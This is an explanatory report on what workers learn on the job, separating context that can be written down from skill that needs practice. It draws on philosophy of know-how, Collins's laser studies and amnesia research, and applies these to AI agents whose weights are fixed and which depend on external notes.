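# What workers learn on the job: context that can be written down and skill that needs practice

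## The two kinds of learning and why the difference matters for AI agents

On-the-job learning is what people come to know and become able to do as they work. Much of it happens without a teacher. Eraut and Hirsh (2007), in *The Significance of Workplace Learning for Individuals, Groups and Organisations*, note that people rarely recognise such learning until someone prompts them to think about a particular experience, because questions about learning make them think of classrooms.

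Workers seem to learn two kinds of things on the job. One is context, such as where the files are, what a term means in this company, and what the boss dislikes. A worker can write that down for the next person to look up. The other is skill, including judgment, which may come only with practice. The difference also matters for AI, because most AI systems that do office work run on models that stop changing when their developers finish training them. These systems can keep notes, but whether notes are enough depends on what they need to learn.

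### An analyst's first eight weeks

A hypothetical analyst joins a company to produce its monthly performance report for the board. After eight weeks, which is enough time for two reports, the analyst has learned at least the following.

| What the analyst has learned | First sorting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sales data sit in one database; subscription revenue sits in a spreadsheet that a colleague updates on the third working day | Context | A colleague could say it in a sentence |
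| The finance chief distrusts the regional margin figure and wants it checked against the ledger | Context | Also one sentence, once somebody thinks to mention it |
| House style: revenue in thousands, no chart with two vertical axes, "fell" and never "softened" | Context | A style sheet can hold it |
| An "active customer" has bought something in the last 90 days; trial accounts do not count | Context | It is a definition |
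| How to assemble the report in four days, when the first one took seven | Skill | The speed came with repetition |
| How to spot a wrong number at a glance | Skill | The analyst often sees the error before being able to say what gave it away |
| Which of the month's changes should lead the report | Doubtful | Past reports help, and so may practice in weighing one change against another |
| When to ask and when to proceed | Doubtful | It depends partly on who minds what, and partly on reading the case at hand |

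Real trainees learn a similar mixture. In *Learning in the Professional Workplace*, Eraut, Steadman and colleagues (2004) followed 16 trainee accountants, 34 graduate engineers and 40 newly qualified nurses. They visited each person twice, several months apart, watching them work for a day or two and then interviewing them. The accountants worked in audit teams, where they learned what the job required and what remained to be done from the client's accounts for the previous year and the current files, and seniors told them the rest.

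In one such conversation, the two kinds of learning occurred close together. A senior told a trainee to check whether seven years of figures were consistent and how they compared with the budget, and pointed out a huge difference in the totals. Another first-year trainee, who was listening, said that the client had standard rates but negotiated with local customers, and the senior said to make a note of that. The remark about local rates is plainly context. The senior's way of going from column to column until something looked wrong is harder to classify. The trainee got a list of comparisons from it, which could be written in a file, but the observers could not test whether the list alone would have led a beginner to the same discrepancy.

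Knowing when to ask for help was just as much a mix of the two kinds of learning. The accountancy firms encouraged trainees to ask at once, since struggling alone held up the team, and that rule can be written down. But it doesn't cover the situations some trainees faced. One with many questions met a senior who made her feel she was a bother. Another reported to a very senior colleague and felt unable to take up that person's time with every detail.

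### Context, skill and judgment

*Acquired context* means the facts, conventions and preferences specific to a workplace that a worker learns there and could put into words. *Acquired skill* means an ability to do or judge something, where the ability improves with practice, whether or not the worker can explain it. *Judgment* is the part of skill that involves deciding well when no rule settles the matter. Eraut and Hirsh list judgments about the quality of work, priorities, questions of value and levels of risk. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. Philosophers disagree about how much know-how is tacit.

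Something counts as context if a person can state it, and as skill if it improves with practice. Doubtful cases arise because these are two different tests and some things pass both. The analyst's ability to spot a wrong number may depend a good deal on facts that nobody has written down, such as that no region's margin has ever passed 40 per cent. Once somebody states that fact, a spreadsheet can check new figures against it. Conversely, a note can record that the finance chief distrusts the margin figure, but an analyst who understands the chief may also foresee an objection to next month's new forecasting method. Eraut and Hirsh treat "personal understandings of people and situations" as a separate ingredient of working knowledge, alongside know-how, book knowledge and memories of past cases.

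They also note that some routines begin as explicit instructions and become automatic through repetition, so an item may not stay in the category where one puts it. The analyst may read a procedure in week one and do it automatically in week eight. Eraut and Hirsh think the usual claims about how much of a workplace's unwritten knowledge people could write down are "greatly exaggerated". Studies that rely on interviews and observation support that view only in part, because they can show that workers failed to put something into words but not that nobody could.

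The sorting in the table is therefore a hypothesis, and a handover would be one way to test it. At the end of week eight, the analyst writes down everything useful and gives the file to a newcomer of equal general ability. The company then compares the newcomer's first report with the analyst's first and second. If the newcomer's report is as good as the analyst's second, the analyst's improvement came from context. If it falls short, the remaining gap is due to either skill or context that the analyst forgot to write down, and telling which takes further work.

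### How a frozen-weight agent works

These AI systems run on large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called *weights*. An *agent* is a model that can use tools to open files, run code or send messages, and then act on the results. Suppose the company assigns the monthly report to an agent.

1. Training ends. Until then the developer's software has adjusted the weights again and again to improve the model's output. From now on they stay fixed while the model is in use, which makes this a *frozen-weight agent*.
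2. A session opens. The model works from its *context window*, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates output. They include the instructions, the request, any documents the software loads, and a growing record of what the agent has done so far.
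3. The agent's behaviour shifts with what it reads. If a user writes that trial accounts do not count as active customers, the agent can leave them out for the rest of the session. This is *in-context learning*: a change in behaviour caused by what the model has just read, with no change to its weights.
4. The session ends, and its contents do not carry over by themselves. Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put it this way in a post that VentureBeat quotes: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".
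5. The next session starts from the same weights. It can differ from the first only in what a person or a program places in the context window, or in what the agent can fetch from *external memory*: notes, files, code or logs that sit outside the model.

Products that seem to offer one continuous worker use this cycle. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes an agent that is inactive most of the time. An event starts a session, and the agent does its task, saves information about what happened, and becomes inactive again. Any continuity the user notices between runs comes from the saved information.

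Developers could keep training a model on its daily work through *weight updates*, meaning further training that changes the model's parameters, but they mostly don't. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the drawbacks: the computing infrastructure required, a new round of evaluation and safety checks for every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities. Without these updates, according to the paper, an agent that has worked out a hard case for one customer must "start from zero" if the case comes up again the next day. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem all work for a company that sells a memory product, so they have an interest in the remedy, but their account of the problem agrees with Anthropic's.

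A formula in *Memento-Skills* (2026), with its symbols simplified, makes plain what can and cannot change in such an agent:

$$P(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} R(c \mid s, M_t)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

The left side is the probability that the whole system takes action *a* in situation *s*, given its memory at time *t*. On the right, the retrieval rule *R* picks a stored case *c* from memory, and the model then chooses an action given that case. The last term, the model's own response to a situation and a case, has no time index because the weights never change. If the retrieval rule also stays fixed, only the memory can make the agent act differently in week eight than in week one. For the report, *s* might be a draft containing a regional margin and *c* the note about the finance chief. The model is likely to check the ledger if the note is in memory, but the same model may otherwise print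 the figure as it stands.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates four conditions for a stored note to help: the note must survive, the agent must find it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the result. An agent can have the note on the margin figure and still fail at any of the last three. Somebody must also have written the note, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. That seems to take judgment, so an agent may need some skill to record its context well.

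Weight updates and external memory also differ in upkeep. A person can read, correct or delete a note. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge in the weights is harder to inspect and edit, though the model can use it without looking anything up. If the company changes its definition of an active customer, someone can edit one line of the notes, but a model that learned the old definition through training might need training again.

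The words "context" and "skill" can be confusing here. Acquired context is a kind of knowledge, while a context window can hold any text, including a step-by-step method. Developers also use "skill" to mean a *skill file*, a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task. Researchers disagree about whether reading a skill file gives an agent what practice gives a person. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can keep learning through its memory while the underlying model stays unchanged. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) reserves the term "internalized memory" for lasting changes in the system's adaptive state, such as its weights. It classifies stored notes as memos, which may improve the agent's performance when they are available but don't change its competence without them.

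### Retention and transfer

*Retention* means doing better on a familiar kind of task when the details are new. *Transfer* means doing better on a new kind of task because of earlier experience. The analyst's third monthly report would test retention, since the numbers are new but the job is the same. A first attempt at the annual budget would test transfer.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures the two kinds of learning separately, calling them memorization and generalization. An AI system works through 200 grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. There are 25 rules, and each comes up eight times with a new grid, so the system can reuse the rule but not the answer. Wrong answers and requests for demonstrations use up a budget. The researchers then freeze what the system has kept and give it 100 new puzzles that use the old rules, to measure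 retention, and 100 that use rules it has never seen, to measure transfer.

The score on each test compares the system with a copy whose memory the researchers wipe before every puzzle. If the wiped copy uses an average of *U*₀ of its budget and the system that keeps its memory uses *U*, the share saved is (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀. For example, if the system uses 30 per cent of its budget and the wiped copy uses 50 per cent, the share saved is 0.4. Without this comparison, a model that could solve the puzzles from the start would look like one that had learned. For the same reason, an office agent's performance in its eighth week doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned on the job.

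Context and skill do not correspond exactly to retention and transfer. House style is context, yet it carries over to the annual budget. Speed at assembling one particular report is a skill, but it may not help with any other task. A test of transfer alone therefore cannot show which kind of learning took place.

### Two questions about agents

When an agent fails at work that lasts for weeks, we can ask whether it lacked context or skill, and which of the two external memory can supply. These are separate questions. An agent might fail because nobody wrote down facts that could easily have been recorded, or it might have excellent notes but lack the judgment to use them.

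We also can't infer the answers from how people learn. A model may already have abilities that a junior analyst takes months to acquire, such as writing clean prose or a correct spreadsheet formula. In that case, the company's facts and preferences could be most of what it lacks. But it could also lack exactly what the analyst learned by putting out two reports and hearing what the finance chief thought of them.

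Whether AI agents lack context or skill affects forecasts of how soon they could take over whole jobs, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others have tied to agents' ability to learn at work. Better notes may be enough to give current models the context they lack, but models may have to keep training while in use to gain missing skills.

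## Arguments about whether know-how can be put into words

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing facts. Some who think know-how is knowledge of facts accept that telling someone the facts may not be enough, so even on their view a handover file might not pass on everything the analyst learned. Their opponents accept that instructions can help.

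### Why rules cannot do all the work

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that people act intelligently by first considering truths or rules and then putting them into practice. He called people who hold this view intellectualists. His main argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always means first consulting a rule.
2. People can consult rules well or badly. A chess player may think of the wrong maxim, or of the right one too late.
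3. By step 1, consulting a rule well means first consulting another rule, about which rule to use.
4. People can consult that rule well or badly too, so they need a third, and so on.
5. Nobody could ever start. Since people do act intelligently, step 1 is false.

Ryle compares this to borrowing: if nobody had any money, nobody could get a loan.

He also imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule, maxim and trick that comes to mind. The poor player memorises them all but may still play badly, because the player doesn't think of the right maxim when it's needed or can't see how it applies to the position. Adding a maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve the problem, because the player could misapply that one too.

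The analyst's successor could have the same trouble. Suppose the analyst writes in the handover file that any margin that looks odd should be checked. The successor asks what counts as odd, and the analyst adds that any change of more than five points since last month counts. But a region that has just sold a factory may move ten points for a good reason, so the analyst adds an exception, and the successor then has to recognise which sales are big enough to matter. Each addition helps with some cases, but the successor must still judge whether the rule applies to the case at hand. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, applies the regress to instruction manuals. Following a manual takes skills, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver, and people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

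Ryle thought that skills can be described. He says it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that people extract rules from good practice to teach it, as the writers of cookery books do. But he thought the practice comes first, and that the rules are "banisters for toddlers", useful mainly to learners. If that is right, a checklist could help the newcomer a lot in the first month but do little for the analyst who wrote it.

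Even plain facts take some know-how to use. Ryle distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". Someone might recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way. Similarly, a newcomer might recite that trial accounts don't count as active customers and then quote a growth rate that includes them.

Critics of the regress argument mostly attack step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports a reply by Carl Ginet: a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, acting on the knowledge that this opens the door without first thinking of that fact. If people can act on facts automatically, know-how might consist of knowing facts without any regress. Jason Stanley adds that if using a fact always took further know-how, then using know-how should too, and Ryle would face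 a regress of his own. Some of Ryle's defenders answer that applying the right maxim takes intelligence even when it isn't deliberate, so it still needs explaining. The regress argument seems to succeed against the idea that people consult a rule before every intelligent act, but it is much less decisive against the idea that know-how consists of knowing facts.

A frozen-weight agent fits the view Ryle attacked better than a person does, because it often loads a note before it acts. But if it needed a note on how to choose and apply each note, it would need another note for that one, and so on without end. Something other than notes has to stop this regress, and here it is the trained model and the software that retrieves the notes. So an agent's competence cannot consist entirely of notes. How much notes can add to a model that already reads and reasons well is a separate question for experiments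 and for formal proofs about the limits of retrieval.

### Whether know-how is knowledge of a fact

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001), partly on grammatical grounds. "Mary knows how to play the piano" looks like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a fact that answers a question. On their analysis, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it. Critics reply that the English wording may be misleading, since French and Italian speakers can say that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Other critics cite brain-injury patients who improve at a task although they can't form new memories of facts or events.

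Swimming is also the standard counterexample. An instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this truth and so knows that this is a way to swim, but may still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson answer such cases by requiring that the person also grasp the way of swimming under a *practical mode of presentation*. A mode of presentation is how someone thinks of a thing. The beginner thinks of the stroke as what the person in the pool is doing, while a swimmer thinks of it as something to do.

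The philosopher John Koethe worried that the idea of a "practical mode of presentation" relies on the know-how it is supposed to explain, which would bring back Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing facts. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the idea can't solve the problem the swimming case raises. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it less mysterious by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations the machine can execute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who represents a task practically in Pavese's sense is able to perform it.

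That is clearer, but it makes ability part of the account. *Practical Modes of Presentation* argues that if people must already be able to swim before they can think of a way of swimming as "this way", intellectualists can't use that thought to explain what knowing how to swim is. Pavese can answer that the ability comes from the representation, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about which one explains the other.

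This remaining disagreement matters little to someone writing a handover file, because both sides can agree with Ryle that the instructor's sentence doesn't turn a beginner into a swimmer. Intellectualists use practical modes of presentation to explain why people can't learn to swim by being told how. They compare it to the difference between seeing a murder and hearing about it from a prosecutor. The witness and the listener both know who did it, but telling doesn't pass on everything the witness has.

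Pavese's comparison also suggests that written instructions should work when they reduce a task to operations the reader can already perform. In an example by Yuri Cath, a man called Charlie knows almost nothing about light fittings, reads an accurate set of instructions and, Cath thinks, then knows how to change a bulb. Presumably Charlie could already grip and turn things. Likewise, anyone who can use a spreadsheet can follow "export the sales table, match it on customer number and remove the trial accounts". "Lead with the change that matters most to the board" is just as short, but it may not break down into anything a newcomer can already do. If this is right, the value of a skill file depends on its reader, and a file that is enough for one model may be useless to a weaker one.

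Stanley also argues that people can, in a sense, always put their know-how into words. A boxer who can't describe his technique can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." But those words depend on the demonstration, so a text file containing only them is no use to a reader who can't see it, though a recording of it might help.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Ryle's poor chess player can explain how to play well but can't do it. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) was interested in the opposite case, people who have a skill but can't explain it. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

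Polanyi argues that people attend to one thing by relying on others. A batter attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. On this account, knowledge is tacit to the extent that people rely on particulars they can't identify. He thinks recognition works the same way. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 facial features, but the result was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, Fuchs hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Polanyi says that medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside.

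The analyst who spots a wrong number at a glance may be doing something similar, looking at the page as a whole and relying on cues that are hard to name.

However, someone else may be able to name a cue that the worker can't. Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters could have told them the right ones. Polanyi accepts this, and says that studies of movement can likewise identify some of the acts that make up a skill. But he argues that people had the knowledge before they could state it. A colleague could look for the analyst's cues by logging every figure the analyst queries and looking for a pattern, and might discover that no region's margin has ever passed 40 per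 cent.

Polanyi makes the stronger claim that an expert can teach a skill without being able to put it into words. He argues that instruction works only through the pupil's own intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. This seems true, but it proves less about skill than it might appear to, because Polanyi also holds that all understanding is tacit, even the understanding of a plain statement. If every note leaves some gap for its reader to bridge, the existence of a gap can't distinguish skill from context, and what matters is how large the gap is for a given reader.

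### What the laser builders had not told each other

The best-known field evidence comes from *The TEA Set*, in which the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied scientists learning to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. They managed it through contact with people who had already built one. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains why a circuit diagram alone could mislead a builder. The diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. Anyone working from it would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long and its inductance (opposition to changes in current) too high for the laser to work. A visitor to another laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

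Hearing the right advice was not always enough either. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) describes how Bob Harrison knew that his laser's leads had to be "short" but made them short by his own standards, and the laser failed. In the end he mounted the capacitors upside down in a strong steel frame to bring their terminals near the electrode. Learning this had taken a visit or a long struggle, but once scientists understood the electronics, they could say in one line that the leads had to be no longer than eight inches.

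In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he first compared building the laser to learning a language rather than collecting separate pieces of information. He now thinks that much of what the builders knew was tacit "for no deep reason". He calls this *relational tacit knowledge*, which people could state but haven't because of their relations with one another. They may be keeping secrets, may not realise what the other person needs to hear, or may not know that something they do matters.

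One laser scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists in Glasgow tried to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. They had hung their crystal on steel piano wire, while their Russian colleague used fine Chinese silk thread. The Glasgow group saw how much such details mattered only after working with him. Collins suggests that slightly fuller experimental reports would help others repeat such results.

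In an office, relational tacit knowledge is acquired context that nobody has written down, such as the finance chief's distrust of the regional margin figure. It can look like skill to newcomers, because only experienced people have it and newcomers get it by working beside them. Collins says that all kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person learning them. So newcomers' need for contact with experienced colleagues does not show that they are learning a skill.

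*Somatic tacit knowledge* depends on the human body and brain, as in balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle make it explicit, though a human learner might not be able to use the result. His example of an old warehouseman shows why there may be other ways to do a job than the human way. The warehouseman can't list where everything is, but he can walk to a part when someone describes it. Numbered racks and a good catalogue could do the same job without reproducing whatever goes on in his head. An automatic check on margins might likewise replace some of the analyst's glances.

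*Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a community. Collins's example is knowing how close is too close when walking near other people in the street, which varies with the circumstances. He says machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. The analyst makes similar judgments about how small a discrepancy must be to let it pass and when a question is worth interrupting someone for. Collins thinks nobody will be able to make this kind of knowledge explicit as far as we can foresee, but he says this is not a prophecy. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence concerns only social interaction and doesn't establish anything collective. If Turner is right, the analyst may have learned to make these judgments from many dealings with particular people, and notes about those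 people might convey more of this knowledge than Collins expects.

Collins counts the rules of language as collective tacit knowledge, yet language models now use language fluently. They learned to do so by training on huge amounts of text, without anyone writing down all the rules. Their fluency is evidence that a machine can acquire such knowledge, but not that a person can write it down.

### The cost of writing things down

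Some knowledge stays unwritten because recording it isn't worth the trouble. The economist Eric von Hippel introduced the term *sticky information* for information that is expensive to transfer. In a 1994 article, he defined stickiness as the extra cost of moving a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The cost therefore depends on the recipient as well as the sender. An electronics engineer might need only the advice to keep the inductance low, while someone else would need a drawing of the steel frame.

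In the warehouse, for example, a company could pay for numbered racks and a catalogue, but if the warehouseman is reliable it may be cheaper to leave things as they are. Collins adds that people can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but not all of it at once. The analyst faces the same trade-off on a small scale. If writing up the oddities of the subscription spreadsheet takes three hours and saves a successor 20 minutes a month, it takes nine months to make up the time spent writing. The note isn't worth writing if the company plans to replace the spreadsheet in six months.

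Agents change this calculation, because software can easily record everything an agent does. But a complete log may only shift the work to the reader, who has to find the line that matters. And an agent can't log what it never encounters, such as a preference the finance chief has never mentioned.

### Four obstacles to a written handover

The dispute yields four different reasons why a newcomer with the analyst's file might still do worse than the analyst.

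| Obstacle | Example from the monthly report | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated: nobody has said it | The finance chief distrusts the regional margin | Asking, or watching someone work |
| Costly to state: people could write it down, but at some expense | Every past oddity in the subscription spreadsheet | More time, or cheaper recording |
| Impossible to state: no description would capture it | Perhaps how small a discrepancy can pass | Working among people who already judge it well |
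| Stated but unusable without practice | "Lead with the change that matters most to the board" | Attempts with feedback, or steps the reader can already perform |

A company could try to identify the obstacle by having the analyst watch the newcomer work. If one remark fixes the mistake, nobody had told the newcomer the point. If the analyst could explain what is missing but would need a week to write it down, the obstacle is the time it takes. If the newcomer can recite the relevant note, still gets the task wrong, and improves over several reports without learning new facts about the company, the note was probably unusable without practice. Practice does not change the weights of a frozen-weight agent, so the agent needs either to have the ability already from training or to have a note that breaks the task into steps it can perform.

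Showing that something cannot be put into words is much harder. Before anyone worked out the electronics, people could easily have thought that builders had to learn the right length for a laser's leads by feel.

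## Laboratory studies of practice, instruction and amnesia

Interviews and observation can't easily show whether practice teaches anything beyond facts, because most people learn facts and skills at the same time. The question is easier to study in people with amnesia, many of whom can talk normally and follow instructions but soon forget new facts and events. If such a person does better at a task on Wednesday than on Monday, the improvement probably doesn't come from remembering Monday's advice. Psychologists call memory for facts and events *declarative memory*, and memory expressed as improved performance *procedural memory*.

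### Getting better without remembering

The best-known patient, H.M., had surgery on both temporal lobes for severe epilepsy and from then on forgot events soon after they happened. His intelligence was still above average, according to *The Nature of Amnesia*. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he could nevertheless learn to trace the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) describes how H.M. improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of the task and it didn't feel familiar.

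Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, found that H.M. kept the skill for a year. The patients in the study also transferred the skill to a different pattern as well as healthy people did, so they had learned more than the route around one shape. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues compared 28 amnesic people with 66 healthy ones on rotor pursuit, in which people try to keep a pointer on a moving target. All 28 amnesic people learned the task normally.

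These tasks train hand movements, but Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) found the same result with reading. They showed people groups of three words in mirror-reversed print. Amnesic patients got faster at reading new words at the same rate as a comparison group, and they still had the skill three months later. The comparison group improved more on words that were repeated, presumably because they remembered them. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's terms to say that amnesia spares "knowing how" while damaging "knowing that".

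In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (1994), Knowlton, Squire and Gluck studied a task closer to judgment. In one version of this kind of task, people see cards with patterns on them, guess whether it will rain or shine, and then learn the right answer. Each card only shifts the odds, so the same cards can come before rain on one trial and sunshine on the next. Amnesic patients improved from 50 per cent correct, the level expected from guessing, to about 65 per cent, at the same rate as the comparison group. After about 50 trials, the comparison group did better. Knowlton and colleagues think that remembering particular trials helps little at first, because any one outcome may mislead, but that declarative memory contributes later.

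Other findings make the division less clear. *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) also found that patients and healthy people learned such a task in indistinguishable ways, but reported that both groups had good explicit knowledge of how the task worked. The patients may therefore have been able to state some of what earlier researchers thought they had learned unconsciously.

*Memory Processes in Classification Learning* describes a kind of judgment that amnesia does damage. Patients with amnesia learned to sort dot patterns into categories as well as healthy people did, but were severely impaired at learning which of three Italian Renaissance artists had painted a picture. Healthy people remembered the individual paintings very accurately and the dot patterns only moderately well, so they may have told the artists apart partly by recalling earlier paintings. Some office judgment may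 work this way too. If the analyst decides what should lead the monthly report partly by recalling earlier reports, a file of those reports could give a successor some of the same judgment.

Stanley and Krakauer raise a different objection. Milner had to tell H.M. what to do every time, and they argue that knowing what to do is itself part of a skill. On their view, practice improved only the precision of his movements, which they call "motor acuity", and he never acquired a motor skill in the full sense. They have a fair point about the word "skill". But if H.M. heard the same instructions on each of the three days, the instructions can't explain why he did better on the third day than on the first. He improved because he gained something by practice that nobody had told him.

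### Training H.D. for a real job

In *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia*, Glisky and Schacter (1987) describe training a woman, H.D., for an office job she needed. She had been a clerk at a large company in Toronto when encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, left her severely amnesic in 1980. The company gave her simpler work, but in 1986 it decided to end that job too.

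The new job was to copy data from "meter cards" into nine columns on a computer screen. Customers used the cards to record readings from rented copying machines. Some of the rules were arbitrary. The "DOC #" column took the last six of the eight digits in the card's serial number, and the parts of the date went in reverse order.

Glisky and Schacter wrote these facts out as 28 sentences, each with a word missing, and H.D. had to type the word. If she couldn't, the computer showed her its first letter, then the second, and so on until she got it. On the next card it showed one letter fewer than she had needed. At first she needed as many as 60 letters, and a card took up to 55 minutes. By the thirtieth card she needed none.

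The researchers then took the sentences away and gave H.D. only the cards to enter. This stage comes close to isolating the effect of practice, because she already knew nearly everything she had to type. In the first session she needed only about one hint for every eight cards. Even so, she started at about 63 seconds a card and took some 1,400 cards to get down to about 14 seconds, which was within the 10 to 15 seconds that the company's experienced clerks took.

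At the company, H.D. entered 1,670 cards in her first three days, and over the following months she got down to about 10 seconds a card. But she still couldn't describe the procedure. When a colleague asked at lunch which department she worked in, she could say only that she was doing a job on a computer.

H.D.'s learning was also narrow. Glisky and Schacter expected this because amnesic patients in earlier work often couldn't use what they had learned when the cues changed even slightly. They call such learning "hyperspecific". They therefore chose a job that needed no problem-solving, and taught every step directly because they assumed that H.D. would make no inferences. Even so, she was slower and made errors at first because the zero on the company's keyboard was one key away from where it had been in the laboratory.

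*Extending the Limits of Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia* (Glisky and Schacter, 1989) describes how H.D. learned a second, full-time job. She had to handle 11 types of document and learn about 250 facts and rules. Many of the rules had exceptions. For example, the document number on an order was usually the invoice number, but it was the order number if there was no invoice number. After training on 40 documents, she entered 240 new ones with very few errors on the first attempt, so her learning was not tied to the documents she had practised on.

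The move to the workplace set her back again, but only for a while.

| | End of laboratory training | First week at work | Fifth week at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per document, mixed bundles | 42 | 62 | 33 |
| Documents entered in the week, all kinds | – | 979 | 1,671 |
| Errors per 100 documents, all kinds | – | 6 | 1 |

The researchers gave H.D. a tray for documents that didn't fit any of the rules. That instruction takes one line to write, but they had to remind her to use the tray for several days, and it took two or three weeks of work before she used it out of habit, without reminders.

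H.D. is only one patient, with unusually good attention, and Glisky and Schacter had no comparison group. They think she relied mainly on the kinds of memory that amnesia spares, but she could eventually name all 11 document types from memory, so her damaged declarative memory may have helped.

Much of what H.D. practised was acquired context in this report's sense. Typing "ST" for a shipping ticket is a convention that a healthy newcomer could look up on a list, but H.D. had to learn it by repetition. So the fact that someone learned something by practice doesn't show that it can't be learned from a note.

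### How a stated rule becomes a habit

The psychologist John Anderson developed the best-known theory of how people turn instructions into skills. In its later versions, called ACT-R, the mind stores facts separately from *production rules*, which link a condition to an action. The rule about serial numbers clearly illustrates Anderson's stages of learning.

1. *Interpretation.* A new clerk remembers the instruction as a fact and works out how to apply it: find the serial number, count the digits, leave out the first two, type the rest. This is slow, and the clerk has to keep the instruction in mind while doing it.
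2. *Compilation.* With repetition, the clerk forms a production rule that has the fact built in: if the cursor is in the "DOC #" column, type the last six digits of the serial number. Several small steps merge into one, and the clerk no longer has to recall the instruction.
3. *Strengthening.* Each successful use makes the rule quicker and more likely to win out over competing rules. The clerk may also learn to apply it more widely or more narrowly.

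Strengthening helps to explain a pattern that psychologists find in many tasks, where the time taken falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A common formula for this is

$$T_N = T_1 N^{-b}$$

Here *T*₁ is the time for the first attempt, *T_N* is the time for attempt number *N*, and *b* measures how fast the person improves. If *b* is 0.4, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about a quarter, so going from one attempt to two cuts it by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000. H.D.'s times roughly followed this curve. Her average fell by about 40 seconds over the first 1,400 cards of pure practice and hardly at all over the next 1,000. But when the researchers added some new keys to the procedure, her time jumped from about 33 seconds to 60 before coming down again.

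Amnesia seems to pose a problem for Anderson's first stage, since H.D. could hardly remember an instruction long enough to practise it. The vanishing cues may have solved this, because the screen showed the instruction again on every card and she could keep applying it without remembering it from one session to the next.

Practice frees attention as well as improving speed and accuracy. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) found that experienced golfers putted better while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their own stroke. A beginner who still has to think through each step has less attention to spare for anything else. An analyst who can assemble tables without thinking about it might notice an odd margin that a newcomer, busy matching columns, would miss. The newcomer's mistake would then look like poor judgment, though the cause would be lack of practice at assembling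 tables.

Anderson's theory also predicts that people can forget facts they once relied on, because the production rule works without them. This could explain why experts write poor handover files.

### One useful sentence and many missing steps

Sorting day-old chicks by sex is a standard example of a skill that people can learn only through long practice. Experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested whether brief instructions could replace some of that practice.

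They showed novices 18 photographs of the relevant part of the chicks' bodies, including some rare and difficult cases. The novices got about 60 per cent right, a little better than guessing. They then read instructions that told them where to look for a small structure that bulges outwards in males but is flat or hollow in females. When they judged the same photographs again in a different order, they got about 84 per cent right, which was comparable to a group of experts. The photographs that novices found difficult also became much more like those that experts found difficult, which suggests that they were now using a similar cue.

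So much of what looked like years of perceptual learning was a single fact about where to look. But the photographs left out much of the job. A professional has to pick up a live chick, expose the right spot without hurting it and judge its sex almost at once. The experiment gives no evidence that a page of instructions can teach that speed or touch.

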